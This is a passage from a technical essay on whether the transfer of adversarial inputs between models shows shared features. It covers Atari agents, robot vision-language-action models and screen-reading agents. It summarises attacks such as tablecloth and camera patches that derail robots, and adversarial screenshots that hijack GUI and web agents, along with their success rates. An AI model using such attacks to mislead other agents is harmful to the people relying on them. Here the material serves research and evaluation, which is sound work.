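High accuracy doesn't guarantee that a particular attack will transfer. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) trained two models to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The linear model added up weighted pixels, and the quadratic model could also multiply pairs of pixels. Both were more than 98% accurate, and over 60% of adversarial images transferred between them.

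They then marked every image at two central pixels, which had opposite signs in a 3 and the same sign in a 7. Their product therefore identifies the digit perfectly, but a linear model can't use it. If the model's weights on these pixels are w₁ and w₂, the marks (1, −1) and (−1, 1) on the 3s add w₁ − w₂ and w₂ − w₁ to its output, which average to zero. The contributions from the marks on the 7s also average to zero.

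Both models were still easy to fool, but perturbations that fooled one did not fool the other. An ordinary faint perturbation fooled the linear model, and changing the signs of the central pixels fooled the quadratic one. Fooling both models required making both changes at once.

This result supports the use of transfer tests, since the lack of transfer correctly indicated that the models used different features. Each model's type limited the features it could use, as is also true of decision trees that test one coordinate at a time.

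Another of their experiments is less encouraging. Tramèr and colleagues took the unmarked digits and shifted each 3 in the direction of the average 7, and each 7 in the direction of the average 3. They used no model to design this edit, yet it fooled all four types they tried:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 98.2% | 39% |
| Quadratic | 99.3% | 51% |
| Standard neural network | 99.3% | 43% |
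| Convolutional neural network | 99.9% | 76% |

If someone had found the same edit by attacking a surrogate, its success against the other models would have looked like evidence for the surrogate. For game screens, a useful control would be edits made from the agent's logs alone, such as moving an object from its usual position when the agent goes down to its usual position when the agent goes up. Edits found through the surrogate should do better than these before their success counts as evidence for the surrogate.

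Large edits also transfer more easily. Tramèr and colleagues measured how far an image had to move in the adversarial direction before each of two digit networks changed its answer. The first network changed after an average distance of 1.64, and the two networks' change points were an average of only 0.32 apart. The researchers' attacks moved images by 5, far enough to take most of them past both points. Moving a ball across the screen is also a large edit, so it may change the outputs of both the agent and the surrogate even if their rules differ slightly.

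### When a small edit transfers

For small edits, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, derive a simple condition. A model's loss, ℓ, is high when its answer is wrong. The gradient ∇ℓ lists how quickly the loss rises as each input increases. Let ℓ̂ be the surrogate's loss and ℓ the agent's. The most damaging small edit of size ε against the surrogate follows the surrogate's gradient, and it raises the agent's loss by about

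$$\Delta\ell\approx\varepsilon\,\|\nabla\ell\|\,R,\qquad R=\frac{\nabla\hat\ell^{\top}\,\nabla\ell}{\|\nabla\hat\ell\|\;\|\nabla\ell\|}$$

R, the gradient alignment, is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose the two inputs are the height of the ball and the height of the opponent's paddle. An agent that follows the ball has the gradient (1, 0). A surrogate that follows the opponent has the gradient (0, 1), so R is 0 and edits based on it don't affect the agent. A surrogate that uses both inputs equally has the gradient (1, 1), which gives an R of 0.71.

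The other factor, ‖∇ℓ‖, is the agent's own sensitivity, which does not depend on the surrogate. A surrogate with an R of 0.2 does twice as much damage to an agent with the gradient (10, 0) as a perfectly aligned surrogate does to an agent with the gradient (1, 0). A high change rate can therefore mean that the agent is easily disturbed. Comparing change rates across games mixes the two factors, while comparing several surrogates of the same agent keeps the sensitivity fixed.

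Gradient alignment can't be computed directly for a decision tree, because the tree's output is flat between thresholds and jumps at them. An experimenter could get something similar by moving each object a few rows and recording how the agent's estimated rewards and the surrogate's probabilities change. This would give a list of each model's sensitivities to the objects, and the cosine between the two lists would be a rough version of R. The result would apply only to screens close to the one tested, because two models can respond alike in one situation and differently in another.

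Demontis and colleagues identify two more influences on transfer that have little to do with shared features. First, inputs that fool the surrogate with high confidence transfer better than inputs that barely fool it. The swap test kept the most damaging of 800 candidates, which probably raised its change rates. Second, transfer is less likely if the surrogate would change a lot when trained on another sample of the same data, which they say can happen with decision trees and neural networks. A change rate from a single fitted tree may partly reflect luck, so the experimenter should refit the tree on other episodes and repeat the test.

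### Interference between packed features

A newer account explains both adversarial inputs and their transfer by the way networks store features. A layer may represent more features than it has neurons if each feature is a direction across many neurons instead of a single neuron. Researchers call this superposition. The directions can't all be at right angles, so activating one feature partly activates or suppresses others. If feature i has strength aᵢ and direction vᵢ, and each direction has length 1, a later layer that looks for feature j reads

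$$v_j^{\top}h=a_j+\sum_{i\neq j}a_i\,(v_j^{\top}v_i)$$

where h is the layer's activity. The sum is interference. For instance, three features in two dimensions can sit 120 degrees apart, which makes each product vⱼᵀvᵢ equal to −0.5. Raising the second feature by 0.4 then lowers the reading of the first by 0.2, although nothing about the first feature has changed in the image. An attacker can nudge many features slightly so that the interference adds up.

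*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) suggested that superposition could arguably predict transfer, but was cautious about its link to adversarial inputs. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) consider superposition a possible main cause of adversarial inputs. In small networks that represent 100 features with 20 neurons, they found that more superposition generally made a network easier to fool, and that training a network to resist attacks reduced its superposition. Their evidence from a real image classifier is less direct because they could not adjust its superposition, but strong adversarial images activated 2.8 times as many features in its last stage as normal images did.

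They also reinterpret the relabelling experiment, arguing that a network can learn from the mislabelled pictures because the perturbations contain interfering combinations of useful features. The experiment therefore can't distinguish between the two accounts, which may well be compatible.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested what this means for transfer. Their small networks received evidence for several classes and had to name the class with the most, but had fewer hidden dimensions than classes. In the transfer experiment, they compared 45 pairs of networks that differed only in their random seed, which sets the starting weights:

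| Evidence for different classes | Transfer |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 33% |
| Linked across all classes | 98% |

Linked evidence limits how a network can usefully arrange its features, so networks with different seeds end up with similar arrangements and similar interference. If the evidence is independent, the arrangement depends on chance. In a network with as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial inputs.

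All of these networks learned the same task from the same kind of evidence, with more than 95% accuracy. In the first row, inferring different features from low transfer would have been wrong for almost every pair. The networks use the same information but encode it differently, so faint adversarial inputs mostly reveal the encoding. In the terms used earlier, they reveal more about shared computation than about shared dependence.

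Stevinson and colleagues also trained image classifiers and found that interference patterns in the last layer were similar across seeds, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99. If game-playing networks behave the same way, faint perturbations should often transfer between agents trained on the same game. But they claim only that superposition is enough to cause vulnerability, and they say other weaknesses may matter more in some networks. Their account also predicts little about a decision tree, which has no overlapping feature directions in common with the agent. Swapping an object could change the agent's action through interference, even if the agent normally doesn't use that object.

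### Two objects that move together

A surrogate can also pass the test by using a feature that correlates with the agent's. In the invented Pong screen, the agent's paddle is at row 51, the ball at row 53 and the opponent's paddle at row 55. The agent moves towards the ball's row, while the surrogate predicts a move towards the opponent's row. The ball and the opponent's paddle are nearly always at matching heights, and the two rules call for the same move on 99% of ordinary screens. Some real agents do follow the opponent's paddle, so the roles could also be reversed.

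| Edit | Ball | Opponent | Agent | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53 | 55 | Down | Down |
| Both up 33 rows | 20 | 22 | Up | Up |
| Both down 33 rows | 86 | 88 | Down | Down |
| Only the ball up 33 rows | 20 | 55 | Up | Down |
| Only the opponent up 33 rows | 53 | 22 | Down | Up |

If the experimenter always moves both objects, the surrogate and the agent respond identically, even though the surrogate is wrong about what the agent follows. The change rate is 100%, and the agent switches to the action that the surrogate predicts. A matched control that moves both objects down doesn't expose the error, because it disturbs the screen just as much and changes neither model's output.

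If the experimenter moves only the opponent's paddle, the change rate is zero. With a mixture of edits, the rate equals the share that moved both the paddle and the ball, so this pair of models could produce an average of 72% if 72% of the edits moved both.

Gradient alignment also depends on which edits are allowed. The two models' gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are at right angles, so R is 0. But if every edit must move both objects equally, the only available direction is (1, 1). Projected onto that direction, both gradients become (0.5, 0.5), so R is 1 even though neither model has changed.

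Using realistic screens can make this problem worse. The most natural-looking edit keeps the opponent level with the ball, so the edits that could separate the two features create screens that the agent rarely sees. An experimenter who discards unusual screens to avoid confusing the agent may discard these edits too. It is better to keep them and measure the confusion separately, for example by moving an object that neither rule uses.

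### How much a transferred edit is worth

The ratio of probabilities that measures the strength of this evidence is called the likelihood ratio. For one transferred edit, it is

$$\text{LR}=\frac{P(\text{transfer}\mid\text{shared})}{P(\text{transfer}\mid\text{not shared})}$$

Multiplying the prior odds that the models share a feature by this ratio gives the odds after the test. Suppose an edit transfers 90% of the time when the models share the feature and 60% of the time when they don't. The ratio is then 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, and even odds become 1.5 to 1, or a probability of 60%. If the edit transfers only 5% of the time when they don't share the feature, the ratio is 18, and the probability rises from 50% to 95%.

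Edits that fail to transfer count too. With a control rate of 60%, each failure multiplies the odds by 0.10/0.40 = 0.25, so one failure outweighs three successes. Now suppose that 72 of 100 edits transfer, which is about the average in the swap test. The combined ratio is

$$1.5^{72}\times 0.25^{28}\approx\frac{1}{15{,}000}$$

The result counts heavily against shared features, because 72% is closer to what unrelated models would produce. With a control rate of 5%, the same 72% would be overwhelming evidence in favour. (Multiplying the ratios treats the edits as independent, which screens from a single episode are not, so the size of these numbers is exaggerated. Their direction depends only on the percentage.)

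The conclusion also depends on the assumed 90%. If adversarial examples transferred only 75% of the time between models with shared features, 72 transfers out of 100 would favour sharing even with the control rate of 60%. An experimenter therefore needs to estimate both rates, and could estimate the rate for shared features by running the test on a surrogate and an agent known to use the same feature.

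Stricter scoring can improve the ratio. A confused Pong agent that picks one of six actions at random changes its action 83% of the time, but picks the surrogate's new prediction only 17% of the time. Suppose that an agent that shares the surrogate's feature changes its action 90% of the time and makes the predicted switch 70% of the time. Counting any change gives a ratio of 0.90/0.83, or about 1.1, while counting only the predicted switch gives 0.70/0.17, or about 4. The stricter score misses models that depend on the same object but respond to it differently, so it makes sense to report both.

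Stricter scoring wouldn't detect a surrogate that follows the opponent's paddle, because both models switch from "down" to "up" when both objects move. Features can fail to be shared in many ways, and each has its own control rate. Random edits can be used to estimate the rate for a surrogate that has found nothing relevant. If that rate is 5%, the ratio is 0.90/0.05 = 18. For the paddle-following surrogate, edits that move both objects transfer 100% of the time, so the ratio is 0.90/1.00 = 0.9, and each success very slightly favours the paddle-following explanation. If the experimenter moves only the opponent's paddle, and the agent changes its action 5% of the time just because the edit confuses it, the ratio is 18 again.

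## Adversarial inputs passed between game-playing agents

To calculate the likelihood ratio, we need two rates, one for models that share a feature and one for models that don't. Several experiments give a rough idea of both by passing small pixel changes from one agent to another, or from a predictor to an agent. Most of the researchers wanted to know how easily an attacker could disrupt an agent, and a large drop in score is enough to show that an attack works. To learn about shared features, we also need to know how far the score would have dropped without them.

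### From one Atari agent to another

Huang and colleagues trained agents with the same network design on Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders, using three reinforcement learning algorithms: DQN, TRPO and A3C. For each game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different random starting weights and kept up to three of the best. They then computed pixel changes that would disrupt one agent and added them to the screens of another.

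Starting weights matter more for game-playing agents than for image classifiers. Two classifiers can learn from the same pictures, but an agent's early choices affect which screens it sees later, so two agents with different starting weights learn from different screens. Huang and colleagues point out that the agents could therefore extract quite different features.

Huang and colleagues found that adversarial changes to the input did less damage to an agent trained from different starting weights than to the agent they were designed for, and less still to an agent trained with a different algorithm. Even so, in most games the changes considerably lowered the scores of agents trained with a different algorithm, especially when the changes were large. Huang and colleagues plot these results without giving percentages.

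We would expect this order if agents with similar training share more features, but also if all the agents use the same features and encode them differently, as Stevinson and colleagues' small networks did. The agents' sensitivity also complicates the comparison, because DQN agents were easier to disturb than the others. In many cases, changing each pixel by 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1 at least halved an agent's score when the changes were computed using that same agent.

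When Huang and colleagues changed a few pixels a lot instead of changing every pixel slightly, the changes harmed agents trained with other algorithms almost as much as the original agent, for most games and algorithms. The fake ball in Pong was one such change. Any agent that tracks the ball should respond to a second one, however it encodes the ball's position, so this may well be evidence of shared dependence on the ball. But bright dots in random places might also disturb every agent, and only a test with such dots could rule that out.

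### Predictors trained on a related task

In *Snooping Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Inkawhich, Chen and Li (2019) tested how little a predictor can share with an agent and still produce inputs that disrupt the agent. They trained three kinds of predictor by watching DQN and PPO agents play Pong, Breakout, Space Invaders and Seaquest. For comparison, they used a second agent trained on the same game.

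| Predictor | Learns from | Predicts | Damage to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator | Screens and actions | The agent's action | About the same as with the second agent, in all four games |
| Value predictor | Screens and rewards | Future reward | Usually needed larger changes to match |
| Next-screen predictor | Screens only | The next screen | Usually less, but about the same in Breakout |

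In earlier explanations, adversarial inputs transfer because two models have similar boundaries between their possible answers. The next-screen predictor outputs a picture, so it has no boundary between "up" and "down" that could resemble the agent's. Inkawhich and colleagues therefore argue that a near-copy of the agent is unnecessary and that a predictor only has to learn a related task, because it will then extract and use information from the inputs in a similar way.

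They express this as an ideal that the predictor should approach. With ℓ̂ as the predictor's loss and ℓ as the agent's, it should minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big\|\nabla\hat\ell(x_i)-c\,\nabla\ell(x_i)\big\|$$

over N screens, where the constant c allows one model to be more sensitive overall than the other. For a single screen, if the gradient alignment R is positive, the best choice of c leaves a remainder of ‖∇ℓ̂‖√(1 − R²). This is zero when the two gradients point the same way. The proposed condition is therefore essentially the gradient alignment of Demontis and colleagues, extended to models with different kinds of output.

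Inkawhich and colleagues offer the formula as theory and don't try to optimise it. Their evidence that the models use similar features comes from importance maps. In a Seaquest example, the imitator's map was the closest of the three to the agent's. The value predictor attended less to the player's submarine and more to the objects around it, while the next-screen predictor had to attend to everything that moved. This roughly matches the order of the damage, but the maps show where a model is sensitive, not what it does with the information.

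The experiment is good evidence that overlapping features are enough for transfer, but a surrogate needs much more than overlap to explain an agent. A next-screen predictor for Pong has to follow the ball and both paddles, so its adversarial inputs could disrupt an agent that follows the ball or one that follows the opponent, and their success wouldn't show which of the two the agent follows.

This suggests another control for surrogates, which is to train a next-screen predictor on the same logs and check whether edits found through the surrogate affect the agent more often than edits found through the predictor. Breakout would be a poor game for this comparison. Inkawhich and colleagues suggest that the next-screen predictor did well there because the current screen almost completely determines the next one. To predict where the paddle will be, the predictor effectively has to predict the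 agent's action.

In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning with Domain Randomization*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2020) also found that transfer depends on the task. They used simulated walking bodies rather than games played from the screen. Their perturbations transferred fairly well to agents with different network structures, available actions or body dynamics, but less well to agents trained with a different reward. This fits the view of Inkawhich and colleagues, since a new reward can make other parts of the input important.

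### Random noise and the choice of outcome

Inkawhich and colleagues noticed that small random noise substantially lowered the scores of ordinary Atari agents. They suspect that the agents were fragile because Atari screens contain no natural noise or changes in lighting. If an adversarial change lowered such an agent's score, any noise might have done the same, so they ran their main experiments on agents that had trained with random noise and could cope with it.

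Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2019), in *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information*, compared adversarial changes with random noise of the same total size. They first trained a network to predict an agent's actions from its recent screens and actions. In Pong, the network predicted 97% of actions correctly, both for the next action and for the next ten. In Space Invaders, it predicted 86% correctly for the next action and 82% for the next ten. They then used the network to compute changes to the agent's newest screen.

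In Cartpole, a simple game about balancing a pole on a moving cart, adversarial changes altered the agent's action more often than random noise did, for agents trained with each of three algorithms. But in Cartpole, Pong and Space Invaders, the adversarial changes lowered agents' scores only slightly more than noise did. Zhao and colleagues criticise earlier work on game-playing agents for not using random noise as a baseline.

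Both results can be true because score doesn't closely track how often actions change. Suppose a Pong rally contains five moves that matter, and getting any of them wrong loses the point. If noise changes 30% of the agent's moves, the agent loses 1 − 0.7⁵ = 83% of the points. If adversarial changes alter 60% of its moves, it loses 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99%. The adversarial changes alter twice as many moves, but the scores are similar because the agent loses most points either way. The scores would also be similar if most of the changed moves were harmless. Zhao and colleagues note that pushing an agent onto a different course often did it little harm.

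An agent's action is a better measure than its score for testing whether agents share features, provided that equivalent actions are counted as the same. The action shows how the agent responds to one screen, whereas the score also depends on everything that happens after the first changed action.

Zhao and colleagues compared the immediate effects of adversarial changes and noise on an agent's actions only in Cartpole, where the agent receives four numbers instead of an image. For Pong and Space Invaders, they altered a single screen and measured how often the agent's action changed a chosen number of steps later. Alterations computed with a model that predicts a DQN agent's actions changed the later actions of agents trained by A2C and Rainbow, more often in Space Invaders than in Pong. But the agent may have reached a different screen by then, so a new action doesn't show that it and the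 predictor responded to the same features of the altered screen. The predictor's high accuracy doesn't show this either, because the predictor also receives the agent's previous actions and may rely mainly on those.

Random noise is also a much weaker control on a screen than in Cartpole. Take an agent whose preference for one action is a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights w. A change of total size κ in the most sensitive direction shifts the preference by κ‖w‖. In a random direction, the typical shift is only

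$$\frac{\kappa\|w\|}{\sqrt{n}}$$

In a model that computes a weighted sum of its inputs, noise is half as effective as the best possible change when there are four inputs. With the 28,224 inputs of a standard Atari agent, noise is 168 times less effective, because a random change almost always misses the few directions that matter. A transferred change could therefore beat noise easily even if the two models' gradients were only slightly aligned. Real agents aren't weighted sums, and the fragile ones evidently respond to noise much more strongly than this, but the calculation shows why beating noise on screen inputs may be weak evidence that two agents share features.

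*Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Environmental State Perturbation* (2025) changes the position from which a game starts without altering the pixels. Starting positions chosen to make four other agents fail also lowered the tested agent's reward, consistently more than random valid starting positions did. The game can produce every screen the agent saw, so strange images can't explain the result. But some positions are hard for any player, and two agents could fail from the same position without using the same features.

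### Changes that carry over to other games

A stricter test of the link between transfer and features uses agents whose games have no objects in common. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, ran such a test on six Atari games. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the formal description of a task such as a game.) Korkmaz took one screen from one game, found a small change that would alter the agent's action there, and added the same change to every screen of another game.

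The table shows how much of the possible score loss each change caused, where 100% means the agent did as badly as if it had chosen the worst action every time. In the "own game" columns, the change came from a different episode of the same game. "Sparse" changes come from a method that favours altering fewer pixels, and "spread" changes come from one that only keeps the total change small. Within each game, all the changes, including the random noise, had the same total size.

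| Game | Sparse, own game | Sparse, other game | Spread, own game | Spread, other game | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 76.4% | 49.6% | 11.8% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| RoadRunner | 96.1% | 81.6% | 64.9% | 91.9% | 2.7% |
| JamesBond | 61.2% | 91.0% | 1.9% | 30.4% | 3.8% |
| CrazyClimber | 98.0% | 99.3% | 95.6% | 3.6% | 5.4% |
| TimePilot | 51.7% | 31.2% | 22.8% | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Pong | 100% | 94.6% | 100% | 96.6% | 4.5% |

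Sparse changes from other games did far more damage than noise in all six games. Spread changes did far more damage than noise in only three games and less in the other three, so the finding depends heavily on how the experimenter computes the change.

Korkmaz concludes that agents trained on different games learn the same fragile features, as Ilyas and colleagues define them. This could mean that the networks have similar first-layer filters for edges or spots, so that one pattern strongly activates both. That similarity would affect how the networks process any image, and it wouldn't help explain a decision in Pong. The agents can't share a feature such as the ball's height, because CrazyClimber, a game about climbing a building, has no ball.

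An adversarial input may disrupt two agents even if their filters are not similar. A few altered pixels might register as a ball in the Pong agent and as an obstacle in another agent, so the same pattern would disrupt both for unrelated reasons.

The noise control can't exclude this, because it matches the total size of the sparse changes but not their concentration. A change of size 1 spread evenly over all 28,224 inputs alters each by 0.006, while the same change spread over only 100 inputs alters each by 0.1 and is much easier to see. A better control would keep the altered values and move them to random positions. Testing the original change on an untrained network of the same design would also show how much of the sensitivity comes from the design alone.

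Korkmaz also draws evidence from the agents' actions, arguing that a change that pushes an agent towards one action on many different screens probably corresponds to a feature the agent uses to choose that action. In CrazyClimber, 70.8% of the altered choices were the same action. In RoadRunner, 27.9% were one of the two actions that move the player left, compared with about 12% if the agent had picked evenly among the alternatives. But the player in RoadRunner generally runs left, so an agent that defaulted to its usual action when disrupted could produce the same pattern.

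JamesBond is another game where the score can mislead. When Korkmaz computed a new sparse change for every screen, the agent lost 9.8% of the possible score, compared with 61.2% when one fixed change was used for the whole episode. The new changes pushed the agent towards different actions, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough over obstacles. From the scores alone, computing a change for each screen would seem to reveal less of what matters to the agent.

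The changes also affected agents trained to resist adversarial inputs. In RoadRunner, such an agent lost 54.6% of the possible score with a change from an ordinary CrazyClimber agent, 39.7% with a change from an ordinary RoadRunner agent, and only 2.3% with noise. This makes it even less likely that the damage depends on features specific to the game.

These results give rough values for the two rates in a surrogate test's likelihood ratio, because an agent certainly shares features with itself and shares no game objects with an agent trained on another game. The ratios are only illustrative, since the figures measure lost score instead of the probability of transfer. With sparse changes in Pong, the ratio is 100/94.6, or about 1.06, so successful transfer would provide almost no evidence of features specific to Pong. With spread changes in CrazyClimber, the ratio is 95.6/3.6, or about 27.

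### Robots and screen-reading agents

Researchers have since run similar tests on much larger models. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as to put the ketchup in a basket, and outputs a robot's movements. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) put a patterned tablecloth in a simulated robot's workspace. They designed the pattern to disrupt one model, OpenVLA-OFT, and then tested it on two others, π₀ and π₀.₅. The table shows the share of tasks each model completed.

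| Workspace | π₀ | π₀.₅ |
|---|---|---|
| No cloth | 89.75% | 94.00% |
| Plain cloth | 75.75% | 92.75% |
| Cloth with a random pattern | 56.00% | 86.42% |
| Cloth with the transferred pattern | 13.25% | 49.00% |

The random patterns had the same contrast as the transferred pattern and nearly the same smoothness, so they are a much better control than plain noise. For π₀, success fell by 76.5 points. The cloth itself accounts for 14 of these and a random pattern for nearly 20 more, which leaves about 43 that depend on the transferred pattern in particular. For π₀.₅, about 37 of the 45 points lost depend on the transferred pattern in particular.

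This is strong evidence that the models share some sensitivity. But that sensitivity is to the tablecloth, which is irrelevant to the task, so it doesn't show that they recognise the ketchup in the same way.

Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Robots Obey the Patch*, also measured how similar the models were internally. They used OpenVLA to design a small patterned patch, pasted it onto the robot's camera images, and tested it on versions of OpenVLA that had been trained further. In simulation, one version's success rate fell from 98.25% to 5.75%. For versions trained separately on each group of tasks, the average fell from 97% to 43.5%. The main results don't include a random patch for comparison.

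Lu and colleagues also fitted a linear map from one model's visual features to another's, which explained about 65% of the variation. They argue that a change that shifts the first model's features must then shift the second's too. If A is the map, Δz and Δg are the shifts in the two models, and ε limits how much the part that the map misses can change, then

$$\|\Delta g\|\;\ge\;\sigma_{\min}(A)\,\|\Delta z\|-\varepsilon$$

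where σ_min(A) is the smallest factor by which A stretches any direction. The result is correct but may guarantee very little. If the map shrinks one direction to a tenth of its length, a shift of 10 guarantees only 1 − ε, which is nothing once ε reaches 1. With 35% of the variation unexplained, ε may not be small. A shift in visual features also doesn't have to change the robot's movement.

Liu and colleagues later tested this kind of patch on π₀ and π₀.₅, which aren't descended from OpenVLA, and compared it with random patches. π₀ succeeded in 63.25% of episodes with the designed patch and 72.5% with random ones. For π₀.₅, the rates were 83.5% and 86.5%, a difference of 12 episodes in 400, which could easily be chance. The random control used several patches while the designed attack used one, so the comparison is inexact. Even so, most of the apparent transfer to π₀.₅ disappears when the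 designed patch is compared with random ones. Liu and colleagues list five earlier attacks on robot models and credit none of them with controls that separate the effect of the design from that of the object carrying it.

A defence can transfer between robot tasks too. In *Robustness as a Transferable Skill* (2026), policies specialised for two groups of tasks succeeded 22.2% and 10.0% of the time under attack. An update that made a policy for a third group more robust raised their success rates to 87.2% and 68.6%. The policies evidently shared weaknesses despite performing different tasks, much like Korkmaz's agents.

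For agents that read screenshots and choose where to click, attack transfer depends more strongly on how closely the models are related. *Environmental Injection Attacks against GUI Agents in Realistic Dynamic Environments* (2025) found moderate transfer between two agents built from the same base model, but a 0% success rate for every pair that included a more distant model. In *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026), success rates between model families ranged from 4.5% to 23.8%. The altered images still shifted the other models' confidence, but rarely enough to make them select the intended item.

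These studies compare pairs of models with each other, which is less informative than a comparison with random images. But a random image should rarely make an agent select one particular item, so counting only that selection as a success partly makes up for the missing comparison. *MissClick* (2026) shows how much the definition of success matters. Screenshots altered to mislead one model, UGround, made another, OS-Atlas, click in the wrong place 39% to 55% of the time, depending on the method, but made it click where the attacker intended only 4% to 9% of the time.

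In the opposite direction, from OS-Atlas to UGround, only 14% to 17% of the adversarial inputs caused a wrong click. Feature sharing and gradient alignment are both symmetric, so the difference between the two directions must come from something else, such as how easily each model makes mistakes or how well the search works on it.

The model used to create the perturbations also mattered in *ARB4WM* (2026), which transferred them between agents that learn to predict their environment. On a simulated arm, perturbations from one agent caused an average performance loss of about 0.76 (on a scale from 0 to 1) in the others, while those from another agent caused a loss of about 0.55. Perturbations aimed at the agents' value estimates transferred better than those aimed at the consistency of their internal predictions.

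Surrogates usually learn from labelled examples, while the agent learns from reward. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) compared image classifiers trained in these two ways. Adversarial images made on the label-trained classifiers usually cut other models' accuracy to below 10%, while those made on the reward-trained classifiers left every model above 40%. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of finding adversarial images on reward-trained classifiers, which are still vulnerable to images made on other models. If game-playing agents behave similarly, adversarial inputs should transfer more often from surrogate to agent than from agent to surrogate, even when the two models share features.

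## Copies compared with independently trained models

An adversarial input made for one agent may also disrupt another because the two share a feature, or because the input would disrupt almost any agent. Researchers can better separate these explanations by comparing copies of the first agent, perhaps with further training, with models that learned the same task independently. If the input disrupts the copies much more often than the independent models, the copies must have inherited a weakness that the task alone doesn't produce.

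This design measures both rates in the likelihood ratio on the same inputs, whereas the 2021 swap test measured only one. But it tests for inherited weaknesses, which are not quite the same as shared features. Two Pong agents trained separately may both follow the ball, so the comparison can miss any feature that every good player learns.

### Detecting stolen agents

*FLARE* (Tekgul and Asokan, 2023) uses this comparison to detect stolen agents. It searches for a mask, a fixed pattern of faint pixel changes added to any screen. The mask should push the original agent and its copies into the same wrong action, but not independently trained agents. Lukas and colleagues had earlier introduced a similar idea for image classifiers. Their "conferrable" adversarial examples fool a network and modified versions of it, but not independently trained networks.

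The experiment covers Pong and Ms. Pac-Man, with three training algorithms (A2C, DQN and PPO) in each game. For every combination, Tekgul and Asokan trained one original agent and five independent agents of the same design, which makes 6 originals and 30 independent agents. Write r for the mask, s for a screen, V for the original agent and a_V(s) for its action on the normal screen. The loss ℓ is high when an agent gives its normal action a low probability on the altered screen. The search looks for the mask that maximises

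$$\ell\big(V,\,s+r,\,a_V(s)\big)-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5}\mathbb{1}\big[a_i(s)=a_V(s)\big]\;\ell\big(i,\,s+r,\,a_i(s)\big)$$

The first term is large when the mask makes the original unlikely to choose its normal action. The second subtracts the same effect on the independent agents, counting only those that normally choose the original's action on that screen. If all five do, and the mask cuts the original's probability for that action to 0.05 but leaves the others at 0.80, the result is 3.00 − 0.22 = 2.78. If the mask cuts all six probabilities to 0.05, the result is zero.

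To get one mask that works on many screens, Tekgul and Asokan averaged the gradient over 100 screens from an episode and allowed no pixel to change by more than 0.05. They then tested suspects by adding each of ten masks for 40 consecutive steps and showing the original the same altered screens. Their measure is the share of altered screens on which the two agents i and j choose the same action:

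$$AA=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[a_i(s_t+r)=a_j(s_t+r)\big]$$

This is stricter than the swap test's change rate, because not every change of action counts. An agreement of 0.5 or more counts as a vote that the suspect is a copy, and the majority of the ten votes decides.

Identical copies scored close to 1.0, as expected, since two identical networks respond identically to any screen. Independent agents scored below 0.5 on average for every original, and the verdict was correct each time. The independent agents' low scores are partly a result of the method, because the search used those same five agents to choose the masks. Ten other agents per original were not used in the search and also averaged below 0.5, but they were trained with different algorithms, which reduces transfer anyway. The experiment did not include agents that shared the original's algorithm but were left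 out of the search.

Tekgul and Asokan also made masks without the second term and without checking them against independent agents. They wanted to know whether a dishonest owner could use such masks to claim somebody else's agent. For each original, they made the masks on the independent agent whose play was most similar, then measured its agreement with the original:

| Algorithm | Pong | Ms. Pac-Man |
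|---|---|---|
| A2C | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| DQN | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| PPO | 0.56 | 0.19 |

These figures are closer to what a surrogate test would produce, because such tests don't screen out edits that also affect other agents. All the agents had four actions, so two agents choosing at random would agree 25% of the time. The Pong agents agreed more often than that, although neither was a copy of the other.

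Under most masks, the two agents evidently chose the same action on nearly all 40 steps or on almost none. For A2C in Pong, the standard deviation across masks is 0.47, close to the maximum of 0.50 possible with an average of 0.45. The 400 altered screens therefore provide little more information than ten observations would.

### Copies that have changed

Modified copies are a better test than identical ones. After 50 to 200 further episodes of training, the Pong copies still scored perfectly and agreed with their originals on 88% to 95% of altered screens. In Ms. Pac-Man, the A2C copy kept its score, but its agreement fell from 82% after 50 episodes to 62% after 200. The other two Ms. Pac-Man copies played much worse after the extra training and agreed with their originals on 11% to 43% of altered screens.

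The result also depends on how the experimenter makes the mask. Tekgul and Asokan compared their masks, which use the full 0.05 allowance, with masks that change the screen as little as possible. The table shows agreement between originals and copies with 200 further episodes, on altered screens where the mask misled the original. It groups these screens by whether the two agents chose the same action before the alteration.

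| Agent | Smallest masks, same action before | Smallest masks, different action before | Full-size masks, same action before | Full-size masks, different action before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, A2C | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Pong, DQN | 0.12 | 0.24 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Pong, PPO | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, A2C | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

With the DQN agent in Pong, whether a copy looks related to the original depends on the kind of mask. The last column, which matters more for explanations, shows that full-size masks in Pong drove both agents to the same action even on screens where they had disagreed. The masks seem to override whatever the agents were responding to in the game, so agreement under a mask is weak evidence about why either agent made its ordinary choices.

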